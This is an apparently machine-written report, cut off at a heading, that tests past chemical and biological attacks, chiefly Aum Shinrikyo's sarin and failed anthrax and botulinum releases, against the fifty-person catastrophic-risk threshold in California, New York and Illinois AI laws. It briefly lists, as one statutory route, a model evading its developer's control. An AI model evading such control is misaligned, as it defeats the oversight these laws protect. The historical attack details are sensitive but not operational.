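# Past chemical, biological and radiological attacks measured against the fifty-death threshold in AI law

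## What the fifty-person threshold says and how to test a past attack against it

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models. The main duties in all three laws concern "catastrophic risk", which the legislatures defined partly as the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The figure of 50 is the fifty-person threshold, and an incident must kill or seriously injure at least 51 people to cross it. One danger behind the definition is that a model could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

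Chemical, biological and radiological attacks outside war are rare, and the same few are often cited. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned diners in Oregon with salmonella bacteria. In 1995 the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. In 2001 letters containing anthrax spores went through the American mail. The common claim that none of the three would have counted as a catastrophe under the new AI laws is right only if deaths alone count. The laws also count serious injuries and property damage, which changes the answer for some attacks and makes it depend on interpretation for others.

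A chemical weapon harms people with a toxic substance, such as a nerve agent or chlorine gas. A biological weapon uses bacteria, viruses or other organisms that cause disease, or the toxins that some organisms produce. A radiological weapon exposes people to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The laws also cover nuclear weapons, but no terrorist has ever detonated one, so the historical cases are chemical, biological and radiological.

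### The definition in California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk under the act is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying such a model "will materially contribute to" casualties or property damage above the stated figures. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of three things:

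- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons route bears on past chemical, biological and radiological attacks.

The Legislature did not specify how likely a harm must be to count as a "foreseeable and material risk". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. Presumably a one-in-ten chance of a mass poisoning would qualify and a one-in-a-billion chance would not, but the law sets no cutoff between them.

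"Materially contribute" is a looser standard than "cause". The model's help must make a real difference, but it need not be the main reason for the harm. The act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form. For CBRN weapons, the help must also be "expert-level", another phrase the act does not define. It presumably means guidance that a trained specialist could give, not just a textbook summary. Help with either creating or releasing a weapon is enough.

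On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so an incident that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 others crosses the threshold with 51 casualties. A stricter reading would require 51 deaths or 51 serious injuries, but it fits the grammar badly because the number refers to people, not to either kind of harm.

An incident that hurt nobody could still qualify if it caused enough property damage. The California Legislature defined property as "tangible or intangible" but excluded any fall in the value of equity, so a stock-market slump after an attack does not count toward the total. An earlier draft, set out in a California State Assembly committee analysis, was broader and covered damage to "rights in money or property". The enacted text covers only "damage to, or loss of, property", which makes it harder to count purely financial losses such as canceled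 bookings or emergency spending.

### Fifty people, often reported as fifty deaths

Many accounts of the law mention deaths but leave out injuries. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group, gives "50+ deaths" as its example of the high thresholds in the California and New York laws. *What is California's AI safety law*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the threshold as more than fifty deaths. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) described the California bill as aimed at incidents contributing to the deaths of 50 or more people. Even a California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 summarizes the bill as dealing with more than 50 deaths, though it gives the full definition, including injuries, further down.

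Other summaries get the numbers wrong. *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Privacy + Security Insider, includes injuries as well as deaths but gives the threshold as "at least 50 people" instead of more than 50. Capitol News Illinois, reporting on the Illinois law, gave the property damage figure as $1 million instead of $1 billion.

An error of one person will rarely matter, but leaving out the injured can reverse the result, because many chemical and biological agents sicken far more people than they kill. Suppose an attack kills 5 people and puts 200 others in intensive care. The deaths alone fall far short of fifty, but under the statute the total is 205 people, about four times the number required.

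### What the text leaves open

SB 53 defines "property", "deploy" and "model weight", but not "serious injury", "single incident" or any of the four kinds of weapon. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the state's law in 2026, does not define those terms either.

The California act's wording gives some clues to what "serious injury" means. The act refers to death or "bodily injury" where it deals with stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, to "serious physical injury" where it requires an urgent warning to the authorities, and to "serious injury" in its definition of catastrophic risk. Because the California Legislature used "bodily injury" for harm of any degree, "serious injury" should require more than a day of nausea. And because "physical" appears in the warning requirement but not in the definition, a lawyer could argue that severe psychological harm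 counts toward the 50. These inferences are weak, since drafters often vary their wording by accident. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors the wider reading in a close case.

A disease almost has to count as an "injury." Otherwise, only the deaths from a biological attack would count under the weapons route, not the people who were infected and survived, and nothing in the text suggests such an odd result.

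The act also sets no date on which the counting of victims stops. Some victims look gravely ill when they reach a hospital but go home two days later. Others die of their injuries after years of care, and radiation can cause cancers that appear decades after exposure.

The term "single incident" is also ambiguous, because attackers may strike several places on one morning, send several packages over some weeks, or return months later to another city. Casualties could be counted separately for each release, or added together for all the releases that the same people carried out under one plan. The two readings give different results only when the total passes 50 but no single release does.

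The weapon terms could cover any toxic, infectious or radioactive material that someone uses to hurt people, including a common food-poisoning bacterium or an industrial gas. They could also be limited to a list of agents with a recognized military history, which would exclude some well-known poisonings regardless of the number of casualties. The broader reading, based on purpose, suits a law about what AI users might do with whatever materials they can get. It is also more useful for comparing past attacks, because every deliberate poisoning can then be measured against the fifty-person threshold.

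California's act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state has no scheduled occasion to settle these questions. Under New York's amended law, an office in the Department of Financial Services will publish an annual report from 2028 that may recommend updates to any part of the act.

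### The same figure in New York and Illinois, and other figures elsewhere

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the amending bill on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word, except that it spells out "fifty", and it has the same exclusion for lost equity.

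Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which has the same casualty and property figures and the same three routes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's alert, calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states and argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard.

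Other bills set different thresholds. As first passed, the RAISE Act covered "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion in property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, used the same figures for a different purpose. It would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows a series of deadline extensions and then, on May 22, 2026, a return to the Senate's Assignments committee.

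California's earlier attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, referred to "mass casualties" from weapons but did not define the phrase or set a number. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, as the law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) recounts. In emergency medicine, a mass-casualty event is usually one with more patients than local services can handle, which in a small town might mean a dozen. A court could have adopted that meaning or required hundreds of deaths.

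| Text | Casualties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Signed March 2026, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Signed July 2026, effective January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | Replaced by the 2026 amendment |
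| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | Sent back to the Assignments committee in May 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", undefined | Vetoed September 2024 |

The difference between 50 and 100 matters for attacks that killed or seriously injured between 51 and 99 people. Every version that sets a number counts the seriously injured along with the dead, so neither the older bills' threshold of 100 nor the current laws' threshold of 50 refers to deaths alone.

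### Applying a forward-looking definition to a finished attack

The definition concerns a risk that a developer assesses in advance, so its requirement that the risk be foreseeable and material can't be applied in the same way to a past attack, which is an outcome. No frontier model helped any of the attackers in 1984, 1995 or 2001. Measuring their attacks against the threshold is therefore a thought experiment. It supposes that a model gave expert-level help, that the help contributed materially, and that everything else happened exactly as it did. The remaining test is whether the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or did more than $1 billion of damage to property.

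The supposition leaves out uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed with a model's help than without it. Uplift is what many people most want to know about AI and weapons, but a historical casualty count records only how an attack turned out without that help.

Past attacks are also limited as statistical evidence, because each supplies only one count of people killed or seriously injured, while the developer has to judge the probability that the count will exceed 50. Imagine a type of attack that harms 10 people nine times in ten and 500 people one time in ten. Most attacks of that type would fall well below the threshold, yet a developer whose model made one possible would face a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe. The probability that ten such attacks would all stay below the threshold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A past attack that fell short may therefore still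 have carried a large risk, and if an attack did cross the threshold, that does not show that anyone could have foreseen that it would.

SB 53 does cover completed harm in one place, its definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has "materialized", but the text leaves unclear whether the harm itself must involve more than 50 people or only the risk must.

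### Five tests for a past attack

Because "serious injury" is undefined, a single casualty figure is not enough to tell whether an attack would have met the threshold. Four tests cover the range of ways to count casualties, and a fifth covers property damage.

- The deaths-only test counts only the people killed. This is the "fifty deaths" misreading, and it is stricter than the law.
- The severe-injury test counts the dead plus those whom doctors classed as severely or critically injured.
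- The hospital test counts the dead plus everyone admitted to a hospital.
- The any-illness test counts the dead plus everyone confirmed ill or injured, however mildly.
- The property test asks whether damage to, or loss of, property exceeded $1 billion.

An attack passes a casualty test if its total reaches 51. The four tests use the totals *D*, *D* + *S*, *D* + *H* and *D* + *I*, where *D* is the number of dead and *S*, *H* and *I* are the numbers of survivors who were severely injured, admitted to a hospital, and ill or injured to any degree. Each victim counts once, so someone who died after a week in intensive care adds one to every total. Severely injured people normally end up in a hospital, and people in a hospital are normally ill or injured, so each total is normally at least as large as the one before it. An attack that passes the deaths-only test therefore passes all four, and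 one that fails the any-illness test fails all four. Most of the disputes concern attacks that pass some tests and fail others.

The severe-injury test comes closest to the ordinary meaning of the statute, but it is hard to apply because doctors in different countries and decades graded patients on different scales, and for some attacks nobody published a grading. Hospital admissions are easier to find but are a rougher guide to severity, because a cautious hospital may keep a patient overnight for observation while an overcrowded one sends home somebody who needed a bed. Patients treated in an emergency department and discharged the same day fall outside the hospital test and belong in the any-illness count. People who came in frightened but unharmed belong in neither, and after a chemical attack there can be enough of them to badly distort the reported casualty figure.

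The any-illness test is looser than the law because it counts every illness, whether or not it is serious. It is still useful as an upper limit, since an attack that fails it cannot cross the fifty-person threshold under any reading of "serious injury".

The property test depends on which costs count as damage. Damage to a thing is commonly measured by the cost of restoring it to its former state, so the cost of decontaminating a building plausibly counts, as does the value of a building or equipment that its owner had to abandon. Medical bills, police overtime and lost trade are much less plausibly property damage. Published estimates of what an attack cost often mix all of these, so an estimate above $1 billion may include much less than $1 billion of property damage. SB 53 does not adjust for inflation, so anyone applying the test to a past attack also has to decide whether to convert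 a figure from 1984 or 2001 into today's dollars.

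## The sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo, 1994 and 1995

The Tokyo subway attack is the best-known use of a chemical weapon by a non-state group. It killed 14 people, far fewer than 51, but it also severely injured about 50 others. On the most common figures, the deaths and severe injuries together cross the fifty-person threshold. The same group's earlier attack in the city of Matsumoto is a closer case.

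Sarin, like other nerve agents, blocks an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals from nerves to muscles and glands. Mild poisoning narrows the pupils, dims vision and causes headaches, and most people recover from it. Severe poisoning causes convulsions and stops breathing. Because severity varies so widely, the total number of people poisoned is a poor guide to how many were seriously injured.

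### Aum Shinrikyo and the two attacks

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind yoga teacher whose real name was Chizuo Matsumoto, founded Aum Shinrikyo in 1984. He combined Buddhism, Hinduism, Christianity and yoga with a prophecy that the world would soon end and only true believers would survive. At its peak the group had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025). *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) gives a worldwide membership of 20,000 to 40,000 and reports one leader's estimate that the group was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995. The money came from donations, expensive courses, a computer business, a restaurant chain, extortion and theft.

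The group wanted political power. Asahara and more than 20 followers ran for parliament in 1990 and lost, and some Japanese analysts think this defeat turned him toward weapons of mass destruction and the violent overthrow of the government. Members had already killed a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara had recruited doctors and scientists from leading universities. The National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024) counts ten chemical attacks by the group between 1990 and 1995. Aum also attempted biological attacks, which harmed no one.

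On the night of June 27, 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in a residential neighborhood of Matsumoto, in central Japan. They were trying to stop three judges who lived there from ruling against Aum in a real-estate lawsuit. The sarin reached nearby houses and apartments and killed seven people. A police laboratory identified the poison six days later. Evidence against Aum accumulated over the following months, but the police did not act on it, partly because Japanese law strongly protected religious organizations from investigation.

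By March 1995 the police were preparing to raid Aum's sites. At about 8 a.m. on March 20, five Aum members released sarin on five trains running toward Kasumigaseki, the station that serves most of Japan's ministries and the national police agency. Olson argues that the aim was to kill as many police officers as possible before the raids. *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, describes the intended victims more broadly, as an unspecified number of passengers. The attack affected 15 stations. The police raided Aum's headquarters two days later. Japan executed Asahara and 12 followers in 2018.

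### Why the Tokyo figures differ

The death toll rose over 25 years. *Suspect Also Injured In Nerve Gas Assault* (The Moscow Times) reported eight dead the day after the attack. The figure soon reached 12, which is the number Olson gives and the one *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) still used. The Tokyo police count is 13, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020). A fourteenth victim, who had suffered severe brain damage in the attack, died in 2020, according to *Japan marks 30 years since deadly Tokyo subway sarin attack* (Tuoi Tre News, 2025).

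The figures for the injured vary much more, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6,226 | People who filed an injury report with the police | Sugiyama and colleagues |
| More than 5,800 | Injured people who received payments under a relief law for Aum's victims | Public Security Intelligence Agency |
| More than 5,000 | People who sought medical help | Byers |
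| Just under 3,800 | People injured | Olson |
| 3,227 | People who went to hospitals | National Academies |
| Nearly 1,000 | People who needed hospital care, some for only a few hours | Olson |
| 493 | People admitted to hospitals | National Academies |
| About 980 | People moderately affected | Byers |
| 54 | People severely injured | Byers |

The two largest figures come from administrative records, which can include people who did not see a doctor on the day. The police figure also seems to include the dead, since Sugiyama and colleagues put the number of survivors at 6,213, which is 13 lower.

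In one breakdown of 5,510 patients, about 4,000 had minimal injuries or none. Fear can cause trembling, a racing heart and fast breathing, which a frightened person may reasonably mistake for signs of poisoning after a gas attack. The National Academies quotes a 1995 newspaper report that blamed the pressure on Tokyo's hospitals on a "monsoon of psychogenic patients", meaning people whose symptoms came from fear. But some of the 4,000 patients with minimal or no injuries must have inhaled a little sarin.

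The Tokyo attack also injured people who treated the victims. Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from the Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* that 135 of the 1,364 emergency medical technicians sent out that morning fell ill from contact with victims. At St. Luke's International Hospital, which treated about 640 victims that day, 23 percent of the medical staff also fell ill this way. None of them died. The AI laws count people regardless of why they were at the scene, so a poisoned paramedic counts the same as a poisoned passenger, provided the injury is serious.

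Olson's figure of nearly 1,000 includes people who were in hospital for a few hours, whereas the figure of 493 is for admissions, which probably explains the difference.

The number of severely injured is the most important figure for the threshold, and its origin is unclear. Byers, a doctor with London's Air Ambulance, gives the figures of 54 and 980 without citing a source. A University of Pittsburgh lecture slide, *Sarin Attack in the Tokyo Subway System*, lists 53 seriously injured, which suggests a common origin with a small discrepancy in copying or timing. The breakdown of 5,510 patients is harder to reconcile with these numbers because it lists 17 people with critical injuries and 1,370 with mild to moderate ones, but has no separate class for severe injuries. The 17 were probably the worst of the 54, and the other 37 were probably classed as severe by some doctors and moderate by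 others.

Hospitals had no common scale to settle such cases. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* (Bourassa, Paquette-Raynard and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the medical literature on sarin attacks and found two papers that described how St. Luke's sorted its patients into mild, moderate and severe. Their definitions differed slightly, and neither paper cited a standard reference for them. Since descriptions of even one hospital's scale differ, the citywide total of 54 must be approximate.

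### Tokyo against the five tests

The Tokyo attack killed 14 people, 37 fewer than the 51 needed to meet the threshold when only deaths are counted. According to ABC News, 27 killings are attributed to Aum over its whole history, and even that total would not be enough.

The severe-injury test adds the 54 severely injured to the 12 dead of the early counts:

12 + 54 = 66

That is above 50 but below 100, so the Tokyo attack would meet the casualty figure in the current California, New York and Illinois laws, but not the figure of 100 in the first version of New York's RAISE Act.

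Replacing 12 with 14 in this sum would be a mistake, because people who died later had usually been among the injured. The fourteenth victim, who had severe brain damage, was almost certainly one of the 54, so moving that person from the injured to the dead leaves the total unchanged. The same is true of the thirteenth victim if doctors had classed that person as severely injured. If they had not, the total is 67.

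The total of 66 would fall to 50 only if doctors had put 16 of the 54 in too high a class. That would be a large error, but a stricter scale can lower the total even further. Using the breakdown with 17 critical cases, and counting only those and the 12 dead, gives 29, which is below the threshold. Figures from the day after the attack are higher. The Moscow Times reported eight dead and 75 people in critical condition, a total of 83. Some of those 75 presumably improved within days, and a few died.

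The total of 66 falls short of the older threshold of 100, but a court could easily reach 100 if it read "serious injury" slightly more broadly than the doctors in Tokyo used "severe." It would need to count only 34 of the 980 moderately injured people, or about 3.5 percent. The attack probably crosses the fifty-person threshold, and whether it would have crossed the older one depends on how a court treated patients near the border between moderate and severe.

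The Tokyo attack passes the hospital test, since the lower of the two citywide figures, 493 admissions, is almost ten times the number required. The patients at St. Luke's alone would have been enough. Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues report in *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway* that the hospital received five patients whose heart or breathing had stopped and admitted another 106, for a total of 111.

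The hospital test is a poor guide to serious injury, because about 95 percent of the people in that total, the 106, had only mild to moderate symptoms and were not in danger of dying. Of the five critical patients, two died and three recovered completely. Someone whose heart has stopped has surely suffered a serious injury in the ordinary sense, even if no damage remains a month later. But a definition that required lasting harm would exclude those three survivors, and perhaps many of the 54.

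Any reasonable figure for the any-illness test is above 1,000. Byers's figures include 12 dead, 54 severely injured and 980 moderately injured, a total of 1,046 people before counting anyone with mild poisoning.

The Tokyo attack almost certainly falls short of the $1 billion threshold for property damage. Sarin evaporates, and the three contaminated subway lines were back in full operation the next day. The largest sums in later accounts are compensation for people, not property damage. The Japanese government provided about $20 million in benefits to more than 6,000 survivors of Aum's crimes and bereaved relatives, and a court ordered Aum's main successor group to pay about $6.7 million. Together, these sums are less than 3 percent of the threshold.

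### Matsumoto against the same tests

Accounts of the Matsumoto attack differ on almost every number. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) is the most direct source, based on the medical records of people who sought treatment and a follow-up of residents three weeks later. It reports about 600 residents and rescue staff poisoned, 264 people who sought treatment, 58 admitted to hospitals and seven dead. An eighth victim died in 2008.

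Olson gives higher figures, with 500 people taken to hospitals and about 200 who stayed at least one night. The National Academies gives lower ones, with five residents of an apartment building killed and 54 people admitted. The Japanese government's figure of about 140 injured comes from criminal trial records, which tend to give low counts because prosecutors have to prove each injury. Sugiyama and colleagues put the injured at about 660.

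Morita and colleagues' figure for admissions deserves the most weight, because they worked from clinical findings and published within 13 months of the attack, and the National Academies' figure is close to theirs. Olson's figure of 500 is also hard to reconcile with their finding that 264 people sought treatment. The gap between 58 and 200 may reflect people who spent a night under observation without being formally admitted, but neither source explains it.

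The Matsumoto attack killed at most eight people, so it clearly fails the deaths-only test. It passes the hospital test, but only narrowly if the low figures are right. The total of deaths and admissions is between 58 and 65, because it is unclear how many of the seven people who died were also among the 58 admitted. The same calculation with the National Academies' numbers gives a total between 54 and 59. All these totals are above 50 and well below 100, whereas Olson's figure would put the attack above both thresholds.

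For the severe-injury test, Matsumoto has no total comparable to Tokyo's 54, but hospital admissions suggest a limit on how many people were severely injured. Seven people died that year, so at least 44 survivors would need to have been severely injured to meet the test. That is at least three-quarters of the 58 people admitted. At St. Luke's in Tokyo, fewer than one in twenty patients were critical. Matsumoto's hospitals may have admitted only sicker patients, since they admitted a smaller share of those they saw than some accounts suggest for Tokyo, but three-quarters would still be surprisingly high. Morita and colleagues also found that almost all symptoms disappeared rapidly and left most people with no lasting effects. Matsumoto therefore probably fails this test. If Olson's figure of 200 overnight patients is used instead, about 22 percent would need to have been severely injured,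 which is more plausible though still high.

| Test | Matsumoto, 1994 | Tokyo, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths-only | 8, fails | 14, fails |
| Severe-injury | Probably fails, no reliable total | About 66, passes at 50 but not at 100 |
| Hospital | 54 to 65 on the better figures, passes at 50 but not at 100 | About 500 to 1,000, passes both |
| Any-illness | About 150 to 670, passes both | More than 1,000, passes both |
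| Property | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails |

### Whether five trains are one incident

The Tokyo total of 66 dead and severely injured combines victims from five trains, which were many kilometers apart when the attack began. If each train were a separate incident, one train would need 51 of the 66, or 77 percent, to cross the threshold. Stations on the Hibiya line were the worst affected, with as many as 300 to 400 people involved at some of them, but it is unlikely that a single train accounted for so large a share of the severe cases.

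The attack would, however, pass the hospital test at 50 even if a court counted each of the five trains separately. The 493 admissions average 98.6 per train, so at least one train must have accounted for 99 or more.

A court would have good reasons not to treat each train as a separate incident. The five attackers belonged to the same group, followed one plan and struck at almost the same moment, and Olson describes the attack as a single coordinated assault at several points. The Public Security Intelligence Agency lists the subway attack as one of the 13 criminal cases in which Asahara was convicted. Japanese criminal procedure does not bind an American court, but treating the attack as one case matches how most people would describe it. Counting the trains separately would also let attackers keep every incident below an AI law's threshold by spreading the same harm over more places.

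The Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks are much harder to count as a single incident. They took place nine months apart, in different cities and for different motives. Both were part of Aum's wider campaign, but if that were enough to make them one incident, the word "single" would exclude very little. The two attacks together killed 22 people, so combining them would not change the deaths-only result.

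### Lasting eye symptoms and post-traumatic stress

Doctors assigned the severity classes just after the attack, when they were deciding who needed urgent treatment. The classes do not identify people who seemed mildly ill that week but stayed unwell for years. If those people count as seriously injured, the Tokyo total could be much higher than 66.

In the largest follow-up, Sugiyama and colleagues analyzed questionnaires that a support organization collected every year from 2000 to 2009. Their sample was 747 survivors, or 12 percent of the total. Among those who responded, 79 percent had eyes that tired easily five years after the attack, and 78 percent still did after 14 years. Between 60 and 70 percent reported blurred vision throughout the decade, compared with 2.3 percent of Japanese men in their forties in a national survey.

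Those percentages cannot be applied to all survivors, because the organization was unable to support 76 percent of them and people who felt well had less reason to attend a health check. In 2009, 302 people responded. If 60 percent of them had blurred vision, that is 181 people. Under the extreme assumption that no other survivor had the problem, the rate among all 6,213 would be about 3 percent, close to the national figure. The true rate is probably well above that, since other researchers found lasting problems with pupils and eye movement when they examined victims. But the survey did not measure how much sarin each person had inhaled or any physical sign of damage, so it cannot establish how many people the poison permanently harmed.

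Tired eyes would not normally count as a serious injury, however long they lasted, but a permanent loss of focus that kept someone from reading or working might. The questionnaires recorded whether people had a symptom, not how disabling it was, so they can't be used to count the survivors whose loss of focus was that severe.

Post-traumatic stress was also common in the same survey. Sugiyama and colleagues counted people as having a post-traumatic stress response if they scored at least 25 out of 88 on a standard questionnaire about flashbacks, avoidance and constant alertness. Over the ten years, 35.1 percent of responses reached that score. In the fourteenth year, 25.8 percent did, or about 78 of the 302 people who responded. The small sample is less of an obstacle here because the threshold is a number of people, not a rate, and 78 exceeds 50 without any assumption about survivors who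 did not take part.

Some of the 78 may also have been among the severely injured, so adding them to the 66 could count people twice. The total is 144 if there was no overlap, and 92 if every surviving member of the severely injured group was also among the 78. The attack would then pass a threshold of 50 either way, but might not pass one of 100.

Questionnaire scores do not establish a diagnosis, but *Post-traumatic stress disorder symptoms in victims of Tokyo subway attack* (Ohtani, Iwanami and colleagues, 2004) used structured clinical interviews. Of the 34 victims interviewed five years after the attack, 11 had had post-traumatic stress disorder at some point. About a third is similar to the share in the questionnaires, but the group was small and may not have been typical. *Psycho-physiological effects of the terrorist sarin attack on the Tokyo subway system*, in which a St. Luke's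 team followed the hospital's patients, reports physical and psychological symptoms that continued for five years.

The statutes do not say whether "serious injury" includes psychological harm, so it is unclear whether any of this counts in law. A diagnosed disorder that prevents someone from working would be the best candidate. A moderately high score on a questionnaire is a much weaker one, because almost any frightening attack in a crowded place could leave more than 50 people with such scores, even if it physically hurt very few. The Tokyo attack reaches 51 without counting psychological harm, unless a court rejects a large part of the 54.

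### Why the death toll stayed low

Poor-quality sarin is the most common explanation for why an attack on a crowded rush-hour subway killed so few people. Aum was also rushing, because it expected police raids within days. Neither problem came from a lack of money or educated members, both of which Aum had in unusual quantity.

Medical care saved some of the worst affected, including the three patients at St. Luke's who recovered after their hearts or breathing had stopped. But ambulance crews and emergency doctors did not at first recognize nerve agent poisoning, and the hospitals learned from television that the police had identified sarin. Nobuo Yanagisawa, a doctor who had treated victims in Matsumoto, recognized the symptoms in news coverage and alerted hospitals in Tokyo. Kazumasa Takahashi, a subway worker, died after removing one of the packages from a train. Some survivors believe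 that removing it saved lives.

Doctors who have studied the attack are confident that it could have been much worse. Tetsu Okumura, an emergency doctor at St. Luke's on the day of the attack, and colleagues state this without qualification and think that rescuers and hospital staff could have been among the dead. Byers likewise attributes the number of casualties to the limits of what the group used, not to any limit on what it could have made. However, they do not estimate how much worse the attack could have been. Passing the deaths-only test would have taken 51 deaths, more than three and a half times the actual toll.

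## Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks, which harmed no one

Aum Shinrikyo first tried to use biological weapons four years before it released sarin in Matsumoto. Between 1990 and 1995 its members tried several times to spread botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that paralyzes muscles, and anthrax, a bacterial disease that often kills people who inhale its spores. They intended to kill many people, but there is no record that they injured anyone. The attacks therefore score zero on all four casualty tests, although the evidence that no one was harmed is stronger for some attempts than for others.

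### The attempts, 1990 to 1995

Much of what outsiders know about the biological program comes from interviews with former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had shown less interest in it than in the chemical program, which had caused casualties. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team that conducted the interviews for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The team published its findings in *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarizes and assesses the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

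Asahara ordered his followers to acquire botulinum toxin after his election defeat in 1990. That spring, members released large volumes of liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. In the fall, police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The arrests led the group to expect a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about.

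The program resumed in 1992, now with anthrax. In early June 1993, around the time of the crown prince's wedding, members drove around the palace and the main government buildings trying to release botulinum toxin, according to Olson. The Kameido release followed at the end of the month, and the group later tried to spread anthrax from a truck elsewhere in Tokyo. In the last known attempt, in March 1995, shortly before the sarin attack, the group planned to release botulinum toxin in Kasumigaseki station. The attempt failed because one member chose not to load the devices with toxin.

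Other claims about the program are less reliable. Olson reports that the group also experimented with cholera and Q fever, and that Asahara took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire in 1993 hoping to bring back Ebola virus. Bleek accepts that Aum dabbled in several agents but thinks it made a serious effort with only two. In *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, Leitenberg (1999) called the published accounts of the program "the serial propagation of misinformation".

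Asahara's criminal convictions do not settle the facts of the biological attacks either. Prosecutors limited the charges to speed up the trial, so the 13 cases listed by Japan's Ministry of Justice include sarin, the nerve agent VX, stranglings and rifle manufacture, but no biological attack. *Anthrax revisited* (2023), a scientific review, reports that Japanese police and intelligence uncovered only a small part of the biological program and that only some of their evidence is public.

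### The Kameido release

The best-documented attempt took place at Aum's eight-story headquarters in Kameido, eastern Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs it from local records, a laboratory analysis and a survey of doctors, and calls it the first documented use of airborne anthrax by terrorists.

On June 29, 1993, five residents complained to the local health authority about a foul smell. The next day there were 41 complaints, and some people reported nausea, vomiting or loss of appetite. Aum members refused to let officials inspect the building. On July 1 neighbors saw mist coming from the roof, and 118 people complained. Officials collected and refrigerated some of the residue without suspecting what it was. On July 2 Asahara gave in to the residents and agreed to stop and leave the building. When inspectors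 got inside two weeks later, they found only black stains on the walls.

The incident was largely forgotten until police investigated Aum after the subway attack. Members testified that they had been trying to start an anthrax epidemic, which they believed would set off a world war and leave Asahara ruling the world. The public learned of this in May 1996.

One tube of the residue still existed. In November 1999, after long negotiations, the local authorities let scientists at Northern Arizona University test it. The sample contained anthrax bacteria, but all 48 colonies the scientists analyzed matched a strain used in Japan to vaccinate animals. That strain is generally harmless to people with healthy immune systems.

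It is still unclear why a group seeking an epidemic released a vaccine. The usual explanation is incompetence, perhaps only a clerical error, but some analysts have suggested a trial run or sabotage by a member. Two senior members instead told Danzig's team that the group knew it had a vaccine and planned to make it lethal. Bleek thinks the group almost certainly lacked the ability to do so.

### How certain the zero is

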